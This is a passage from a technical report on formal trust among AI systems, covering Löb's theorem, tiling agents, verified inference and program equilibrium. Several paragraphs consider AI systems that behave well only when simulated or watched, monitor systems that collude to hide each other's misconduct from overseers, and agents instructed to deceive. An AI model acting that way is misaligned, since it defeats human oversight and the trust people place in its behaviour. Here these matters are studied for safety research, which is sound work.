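2. "L is provable" is itself provable, because T can confirm the proof of L step by step.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together make p provable.
4. Since □p ⇒ p, it follows that p.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if L is provable, then p. This is equivalent to L, so L now has a proof.
6. L is therefore provable, and by step 5, p follows.

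The theorem means that T proves "if p is provable, then p" only when it can also prove p outright.

### Four minutes of heating

For n = 3, safe(n) is the statement 50 ≤ 50. A1 can prove it directly, so the second line of the argument causes no problem. For n = 4, safe(n) is 53 ≤ 50, and A1 needs to prove

```
□(53 ≤ 50)  ⇒  53 ≤ 50
```

By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 53 ≤ 50. T also proves that 53 > 50, so if T is free of contradictions, it cannot prove this line.

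A1 can easily prove that four minutes of heating is unsafe, but it can't prove that A2 won't heat for that long. If T contained a contradiction, A2 could find a proof of any statement, including 53 ≤ 50. To rule this out, A1 would have to prove that T is consistent, but a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel proved this in 1931, and it also follows from Löb's theorem when p is a false statement such as 53 ≤ 50.

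A1 could still approve A2's actions individually by proving each one safe. But A1 would then have to find all the proofs itself instead of leaving them to A2, and it may be unable to if A2 is much more capable.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) identified this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* and called it the *Löbian obstacle*. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a pattern of repeating tiles. The obstacle can arise even if A2 is no more capable than A1. For example, if A1 had to prove that leaving itself running until tomorrow is safe, tomorrow's A1 would take the place of A2.

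### Ways round the obstacle

A1 can use a stronger logic than its successor. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic, and let T1 be T0 plus an axiom that T0 contains no contradiction. T2 adds the same axiom about T1, and so on. If A1 uses T1 and A2 uses T0, A1 can show that A2 will never heat for four minutes, because a proof in T0 that 53 ≤ 50 would contradict T0's proof that 53 > 50, and T1's extra axiom rules out contradictions in T0.

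However, each successor uses up one axiom. An agent that starts with T100 can approve a chain of 100 successors, but the last one has only T0 and can't approve another like itself. Starting with T1000 makes the chain longer but still finite. Each successor also reasons in a weaker logic than its predecessor, though this would hardly matter for a simple system such as a heater.

The extra axiom lets A1 trust T0 only for some kinds of statement. If T0 is consistent, its proofs that something bad never happens can be trusted, but its proofs that something good eventually happens may still be wrong. A2 might prove that the reactor will eventually finish its work, and A1 would have no grounds for believing it. A1 could add an axiom for those statements too, but each further assumption about its successor's proofs could be false.

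Another approach changes what A1 has to prove. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) finds that basic tiling seems to work if an agent proves that safety proofs will exist, instead of proving safety directly. For the heater, A1 would prove only the first line of its argument, that A2 heats only when T proves it safe. The rule can also require A2 to demand the same of its own successor, so the chain need not end.

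A1 then never concludes that A2's actions are safe. Someone else has to infer "true" from "provable", as the developers do whenever they trust T. The rule also ties every successor to T. If a later agent discovered a better logic, it could act on proofs in that logic only after translating them into T, and some might have no translation.

The remaining approach gives up certainty. An agent can consider it 99.99% likely that proofs in T are right without proving it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had not shown that such agents would approve their successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome. They study several versions of *updateless decision theory*, in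 which an agent chooses a policy in advance for everything it might observe.

Small chances of failure add up over many generations. If each change independently has a 99.99% chance of preserving the guarantee, the chance that 10,000 changes all preserve it is only about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the chance of failure at each change must be about one in a million.

### Gödel machines

In 2003, ten years before the work on tiling, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, the best-known design for a system that rewrites itself on the basis of proofs. One part of the machine acts in the world, and another searches for proofs about the machine's own program. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, software and goal, and what it assumes about its environment. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that making the change now serves its goal better than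 continuing to search for another. It may rewrite any part of its program, including the part that searches for proofs.

Some improvements would be straightforward. If the program sorts lists by repeatedly swapping neighbouring elements, a list of 1,000 items can take 499,500 comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts small pieces and then combines them, needs fewer than 9,000. The machine could prove that both methods return the same list and that merge sort is faster. The proof doesn't depend on what the machine will prove later.

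A new proof searcher is a harder case, because much of its value lies in the rewrites it will approve later. To count these as improvements, the current machine has to assume that any rewrite the new searcher proves to be an improvement really is one. If both searchers use the same axioms, the machine runs into the same difficulty as A1.

A Gödel machine also has to prove more than a compiler, whose new version only has to behave like the old one. The Gödel machine must prove that a change will bring better results in its environment, which requires an accurate model of that environment. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that modifies its own code, tests each new version on programming tasks instead of proving that it is better.

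### Why the compiler escapes

The theorem about C is that the compiler preserves the behaviour of every program, including C itself, so the compiler's induction never uses the step from "provable" to "true". What later versions might prove doesn't matter, because compiling doesn't involve proving anything. When engineers write a new version of C, they supply a new proof in the same fixed logic. They trust that logic and its checker for reasons such as years of use and inspection, and don't need a proof within the logic that it is reliable.

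An agent can avoid the problem in the same way if its successor calculates instead of searching for proofs. For example, if A2 calculates 41 + 3n and turns on the heater when the result is at most 50, A1 can use the methods from the binary search to prove that A2 is safe. This also works if a fixed gate does the calculation and all successors must act through it.

The obstacle returns when nobody can write down such a calculation in advance. A successor that designs new chemical processes, for example, may need a new safety argument for each one, and A1 would have to judge those arguments before they exist. The developers could still put a fixed proof checker in front of the equipment and decide to trust it. Löb's theorem therefore restricts the agent more than the developers, who already relied on a logic that can't prove its own consistency.

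### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

One defender of the research, writing in the LessWrong discussion of *Tiling Agents*, concedes that its value for building safe AI is "neither obvious nor certain". The problem might turn out to be shallow, and whoever builds advanced AI might solve it while working on something else. But the defender argues that clearly defined problems are rare in this field, and that researchers learn more from finding out whether a proof works than from verbal arguments.

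Sceptics point out that people change their habits and predict their own behaviour without proving that their reasoning is sound. Neural networks don't run on proofs either. A company that trains a new model decides whether to use it by testing it, which doesn't require the proof step that Löb's theorem blocks. Some sceptics add that Löb's theorem should be as harmless as Rice's theorem, since engineers verify programs every day despite Rice's theorem. The comparison is only partly right, because developers can choose a successor that calculates, just as they can choose programs that are easy to verify, but an agent with A1's rule can't approve even an exact copy of itself.

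The defenders have a better reply, based on reliability. People often misjudge changes to themselves, and nobody has shown that their judgment would stay reliable over thousands of deep changes to a mind. An AI system that needed a failure rate of one in a million per change might have to rely on formal proofs, and then the obstacle would matter. But no such system exists yet, and it may never be the most practical kind to build.

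A more basic problem for today's language models is that no one has stated exactly what it means for a model not to deceive people. A1's guarantee was an inequality, which it could state exactly and pass on, but a language model has no such theorem about deception to pass on to its successor. Developers can keep a verified gate like PocketFlow's when they replace the model behind it, but the gate's proof doesn't cover a successor that the model trains or runs on a computer without the gate.

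## Trust between AI systems that do not trust each other

Two agents from rival companies each have to decide how far to trust the other. If agent A offers agent B a program, B needs to know whether the code is safe to run, and a proof attached to the code can settle that. If A offers to do something for B, such as look after a deposit, B needs to know whether it can rely on A, which takes more than a proof about a program.

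### A market in verified modules

In *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, Chlipala imagines a worldwide market in which AI agents try out different ideas and sell the best results to one another, even to competitors. He compares this to bacteria, which pass genes to their neighbours. An agent can copy software instantly, whereas people take years to learn a skill, so the slow part for an agent is deciding whether to accept the software.

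Suppose an AI system, B, wants a sorting module from another system, A. B publishes a specification that requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, in sorted order, and forbids the module from accessing any other data. A sends a module with a proof that it meets the specification. B checks the proof and adds the module to its own software, without having to judge whether A is trustworthy. B runs the module on its own computer, so it knows that the code it checked is the code that runs.

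Chlipala thinks the most dangerous case is one in which everybody means well. An honest seller may overlook a bug that appears only in rare circumstances, and the buyer may be in those circumstances. A signature can't catch such a bug, but a proof that the code meets its specification rules out any bug that violates the specification.

B has to see the module to check the proof, and could then keep it without paying. To prevent this, A could first send a *zero-knowledge proof*, which would show that A has a module meeting the specification without revealing the module. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest combining such proofs with proof-carrying code to control what each party reveals. The market also works only if the buyer can specify what it wants. This is feasible for sorting, compression and encryption, but nobody could write a specification for a module that gives good legal advice.

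### From safe code to a reliable partner

Now suppose A runs an escrow service, which holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive. B wants to leave $1,000 with it. A sends B the escrow program and a proof that the program never pays out a deposit without the depositor's approval. B might reason as follows:

```
1. A and B accept the same logic and the same specification.
2. A can afford to find the proof, and B can afford to check it.
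3. B's checker accepts only valid proofs.
4. The program that A proved is the program that A runs.
5. The proved property is all that B needs from A.
----------------------------------------------------------------
B can rely on A.
```

A and B can easily share a logic, since B can install a checker for whatever logic A uses, but agreeing on a specification takes more work. If the contract says that B must approve payment once the goods "arrive", A may count a data file as delivered when it leaves A's computer, while B may count it only when B can open it. Honest parties can disagree in this way, much as the agents in the CLEVER audit sometimes wrote defensible specifications that differed from a sound reference. However, A and B can compare their specifications before any money moves, so a disagreement delays the deal but does not lose them the deposit.

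The proof should be affordable for a small escrow program, since proving a small function with AI now costs about a dollar. The proof checker is a greater concern between rivals than between friends, because a rival has a motive to look for errors like those in Lean's kernel. B can reduce this risk by using several checkers.

All three conditions also apply to the market in modules, but the condition that A runs the program it proved is new. The escrow program runs on A's computer, so A can send B one program and run another. The proof would still be valid, but the program it covers would not control B's money. A could also run the proved program for a year and replace it once the deposits reached a million dollars.

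### Evidence from hardware

*Attestation* is a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor. When A loads the escrow program, the processor computes a fingerprint, a short number that in practice no other program shares. B sends a random number, which the processor signs together with the fingerprint so that A can't reuse an old statement. B then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the proved program.

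*AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organization FAR.AI, notes that modern processors and some AI chips already support this. AI companies also want such features to protect themselves. For example, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on tools to protect model weights and users' data.

B then has to trust the manufacturer and the physical chip. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a post on noze's company blog, NVIDIA's attestation for its H100 chip does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This may be acceptable to a cloud customer who mainly fears hackers, but it is a serious gap for B, because the party B distrusts has the chip in its own building. B could insist that a neutral company host the program.

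A blockchain avoids this dependence on one owner's chip. Many computers run the same small program and compare the results, so A can't secretly run a different one. This works for an escrow program but would be very expensive for a large neural network.

### Proving which model wrote an answer

Cryptography can provide evidence about a neural network without trusted hardware. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint of the model's weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights, applied to the prompt, produce that answer.

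The check has to be much cheaper than running the model, and randomness makes this possible. Most of a network's work is multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose A claims that M times N equals P:

```
M = 1  2        N = 5  6        P = 19  22
    3  4            7  8            43  51
```

B picks two random numbers, such as r = (1, 2), and compares M(Nr) with Pr. Nr is (17, 23), so M(Nr) is (63, 143), but Pr is (63, 145). The claim is false, and the last entry of P should be 50. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million. If B draws each random number from two billion possibilities, a false table has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. Practical systems extend random checks to the whole network, and some hide the weights from B.

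Until recently, the cost ruled this out for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take 18 days, plus 23 days for commitments. The table compares this generation of systems with two from November 2026. The hardware differs, so the times are only roughly comparable:

| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time |
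|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion parameters | 16 tokens | 526 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | one inference | 388 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion | one pass through the network | 803 s |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | one token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |

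*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives the figure for DeepProve, which ran on an ordinary processor. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the figure for the smaller Llama-2 model. Anthropic's figure for VerInf comes from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a 40- to 64-fold improvement over zkLLM per parameter and token. The 18-day estimate makes the improvement look far larger because it assumes a separate proof for every token, whereas Sable proves a whole sequence at once. A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. For 4,096 tokens, it costs about 6.4 cents and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Sable proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable is meant for models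 whose weights are already public.

FlashProve, which Anthropic built with outside collaborators, hides the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it processes about 110 tokens per second on a single H100, using 72 to 94 times the computing resources of ordinary inference. That speed is for batches of requests. *Maverick* (2026), a rival system that happens to share its name with the model, cites 58.8 seconds for a single request. Both figures can mislead because, by default, each proof covers only the one token that follows the window of text. Users can have FlashProve check every token of a reply, but only against a looser standard.

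FlashProve's developers proved its protocol sound in Lean, but they don't promise that the research paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, which is a familiar security weakness.

Both systems prove statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because floating-point results can depend on details such as the order of additions. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5 picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary inference matched FlashProve's version at every position. To offer proofs, a provider therefore has to serve the whole-number model in place of its existing one.

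Methods that need less computation offer weaker guarantees. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to the whole computation and then reveals only sampled parts, which the client checks in about 12 milliseconds. If the provider altered 1% of the parts, 300 random samples would miss this about 5% of the time. They would almost always miss a change to one part in a million. *Maverick* requires no extra work from the provider, but the client has to store 3.3 gigabytes of data for Llama 4 and check the computation as it happens.

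### Knowing the model is not enough

Suppose A attaches a valid proof that a certain model wrote its answer. The proof identifies the model but doesn't show that the model is honest. It is useful if B has other evidence about the model, such as an independent evaluator's tests of the version with the same fingerprint. Such tests cover only some of the model's possible inputs.

A also controls everything around the model. If the model chooses its words partly at random, A can run it a hundred times and send B the answer it likes best. Sable prevents this by fixing the random choices with a number that A doesn't choose, but FlashProve doesn't check random choices. Neither system shows what A does after sending the answer.

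The last condition in B's argument, that the proved property is all B needs, is the hardest to meet when a neural network makes the decisions. It is easy to meet for the deposit, because "never pay without approval" is a complete rule that a short program can follow. But suppose A's escrow service also settles disputes, and a language model decides whether a translation is good enough for the seller to be paid. B needs the model to judge fairly, but nobody has a specification of fairness, and even with one, current methods couldn't prove that a large network meets it.

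A proof can still show B how much money it has to trust A with. If a gate is proved to stop A's model from awarding more than $100 of B's money in a day, B knows the most it can lose that day, which may be enough for B to do business with A.

### Programs that read each other

In some situations, the property B needs is simple enough to state exactly. Suppose A and B have each promised to send the other some data, and both must act before seeing what the other does. Each can deliver (cooperate) or withhold (defect), with these payoffs:

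| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. A does better by defecting whatever B does, since it gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true of B, so both defect and get 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

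In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz considered what happens if the players submit programs, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player can do better by submitting a different one. His example was this program:

```
if the other program's code is identical to mine:  cooperate
otherwise:                                         defect
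```

If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and so gets at most 1. This pair is therefore an equilibrium in which both players cooperate, even though no court punishes defection and the game is played only once.

However, Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a single comment to one of the programs makes both defect. Two companies that write their programs independently would almost never cooperate.

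### FairBot

A less fragile program looks at what the other program does instead of how its text reads. FairBot, which Bárász and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, analysed, follows this rule:

```
if T proves that the other program cooperates with me:  cooperate
otherwise:                                              defect
```

Here T is a logical system, as in the previous section. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as T proves only true statements, because FairBot then cooperates only when the other program does too. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so they might wait for each other forever.

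Let a stand for "A's program cooperates" and b for "B's program cooperates", with □ for "T proves" as before. T can establish two facts by examining the programs:

```
a  ⇔  □b        A's program
b  ⇔  □a        B's program
```

Mutual cooperation follows in four steps:

1. Suppose T proves "a and b". Then T proves a, and T also proves b.
2. Since T proves b, A's program cooperates. Since T proves a, B's program cooperates. So "a and b" is true.
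3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □(a and b) ⇒ (a and b).
4. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves "a and b". Both programs find the proof they are looking for, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem prevented the heater agent from approving its successor, but here it makes cooperation possible. A proof that both FairBots cooperate makes them cooperate, whereas a proof that 53 ≤ 50 would not make that inequality true.

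The derivation doesn't compare the programs' texts, so two companies could write their FairBots in different programming languages, provided T can prove the two facts about them. The pair is also an equilibrium. If one player submits a different program, FairBot cooperates only if that program does, so that player gets at most 3.

### A limit on the search

This FairBot can't exist as an ordinary program, because its search for a proof never ends if the other program defects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which stops searching after trying every text of up to k characters.

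Two DUPOCs cooperate whenever k is large enough, though most people expect them to defect. A proof that A cooperates seems to need a proof that B finds a proof that A finds a proof, and so on, which would never fit into k characters. When Critch and colleagues surveyed about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the search would fail.

The reason is a version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved for limited searches. Let p(k) be the statement that DUPOC with limit k cooperates with its copy. DUPOC's program makes it easy to prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Critch's theorem then yields a proof of p(k) for every k above some threshold. One argument covers all these values, so its length is fixed. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, and one million has only seven. The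 proof therefore fits within k characters once k is large. With a limit of 10 characters, no proof would fit and both programs would defect.

The result also holds when cooperation is likely but not certain. If each program cooperates with 90% probability once it has proved that the other cooperates with at least 90% probability, the two cooperate with each other at least 80% of the time.

### Programs that fail to cooperate

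The opposite default looks friendlier. CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", gives the other program the benefit of the doubt and never exploits a program that cooperates. But the same theorem applies to it with "defect" in place of "cooperate", so two CUPODs prove each other's defection and defect. Critch and colleagues found the same pattern in programs that reason about the consequences of their own choice:

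| Program's rule | Two copies with a large search limit |
|---|---|
| Defect unless there is a proof that the other cooperates | both cooperate |
| Cooperate unless there is a proof that the other defects | both defect |
| Cooperate only with a proof of "if I cooperate, the other cooperates" | both cooperate |
| Defect only with a proof of "if I cooperate, the other defects" | both defect |

Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions, such as companies, that cooperate only because they know little about each other may stop once they reveal their inner workings. A company that expects to do this should first adopt a policy of cooperating when it can confirm that the other side will cooperate too.

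Pairs of different programs are harder to analyse. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. They reasoned that swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so their proof searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, but no program can exploit DUPOC in this way. Both searches should therefore fail, leaving DUPOC to defect and CUPOD to cooperate by default. Critch and colleagues couldn't complete the argument because the proof checker inside the programs treats the two words differently. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) report that they settled the question by making this kind of swap rigorous, and that they checked their theory in Lean.

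DUPOC also defects against programs that would cooperate but are too badly written for it to analyse. This gives others a reason to write clear code.

Trying every candidate proof in order would be far too slow, but Critch and colleagues note that two programs finish in a fraction of a second if they try the right proof first. A player could therefore attach the proof to its program, as in proof-carrying code, and the other player would only have to check it.

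### Simulation instead of proof

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on. Each level has a 5% chance of ending the simulation with "cooperate", so on average it stops after 20 levels. Every level above copies that move, so both programs cooperate.

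Oesterheld's program loses a little to programs that always defect, because it cooperates with them 5% of the time. Such a program gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, slightly more than the 1 it would get from DUPOC, but far less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

Oesterheld argues that simulation takes less computing than searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues reply that a well-directed proof search can be faster, because one proof can replace a whole chain of simulations. Simulation also has an advantage when a neural network makes the decision, since anyone who has the weights can run the network, while nobody can prove much about what a large one will do. But the simulation must match the real situation exactly, or the network could detect it and behave well only when simulated.

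### Language models in these games

Language models can also judge code without proofs or simulations. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of other players' programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability by asking models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was replaced by gibberish.

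Newer models would probably do better. Even so, a model that is right 88% of the time offers much less protection against a hostile opponent than that figure suggests, because the opponent can look for a program that the model misjudges rather than submit a random one.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each match, the agents could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model in two simple games with ten runs of each pairing. An earlier study found that agents trained by trial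 and error didn't learn to cooperate even when they could see each other's workings.

### Reasons not to open the code

Program equilibrium assumes that each player sees the code the other actually runs, so the players still need attestation or something like it. Even with attestation, companies have good reasons to refuse to reveal their code.

Much of an AI company's value lies in its code and weights, which it may not want to reveal. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a secret program cooperates without revealing the program. But somebody would first have to prove that the program cooperates, which is impractical if it is a large neural network. A more realistic solution is for the network to write a short program that plays in its place, as in the experiments with Kimi K2. The other side then has to analyse only the short program. This works for decisions that the network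 can settle in advance, provided that it can act only through that program.

An agent that can read another agent's code may also be able to exploit it. DUPOC is safe in the prisoner's dilemma, but other games carry more risk. Suppose A and B have to divide $10, and A makes an offer that B can only accept or refuse. If A reads B's program and sees that it accepts any offer above zero, A will offer one cent. B could submit a program that refuses anything below $5, but if A has submitted one that never offers more than $4, both get nothing. Readable code makes such threats credible but doesn't determine who should give way. It also helps a hostile reader find bugs.

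Sometimes the public has reason to prefer that AI systems not trust each other. Several safety methods have one AI system check or argue against another. If both systems would gain by keeping quiet about each other's misconduct, but each is tempted to report the other, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" means colluding against their overseers. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, an equilibrium could sustain more cooperation when the programs knew more about each other. Cooperation also spread further when the programs that earned more became more common. The researchers conclude that developers should control how much such systems can find out about each other.

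### Repeated dealing, reputation and contracts

People often do business with strangers without knowing their intentions. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists several arrangements that make this possible, including repeated games, norms such as tit-for-tat, outside rewards and binding commitments.

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma again and again, and each stops cooperating for good if the other ever defects. Let d be the probability that there will be another round. An agent that always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − d) in total. An agent that defects now gets 5, and then 1 in each later round. Cooperation pays if

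```
3 / (1 − d)  ≥  5 + d / (1 − d),     that is,  if  d ≥ 1/2
```

A 50% chance of meeting again is therefore enough to deter cheating, and neither side needs to see any code. Reputation has the same effect between strangers, because an agent that cheats one partner loses business with others who hear of it.

This works less well when a single betrayal brings a large reward. If the reward for defecting against a cooperating partner were 500 instead of 5, d would have to be at least 99.6%. An agent could cooperate for years and then defect when the reward was large enough. AI agents can also be easy to copy and rename, so an agent that cheated could return the next day under a new name.

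Contracts can cover parties that will never meet again, but they need a court and an owner with something to lose. A record of who relied on which answer, such as the ledger that Avni and colleagues propose, would at least give the court evidence. Legal proceedings would still be slow for agents that complete thousands of deals an hour.

Proofs can help with contracts even if neither agent can read the other. Suppose each side first places a deposit worth 3 with a small, proved escrow program on a blockchain, and loses the deposit if it withholds its data. If the other side delivers, withholding yields 5 − 3 = 2 and delivering yields 3. If the other side withholds, withholding yields 1 − 3 = −2 and delivering yields 0. Each side therefore does better by delivering, whatever the other does. Both can check the escrow program, and neither has to know anything about the other's network. However,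 the program must be able to check whether each side has delivered. It can check a data file by comparing fingerprints, but somebody still has to judge whether a translation is good.
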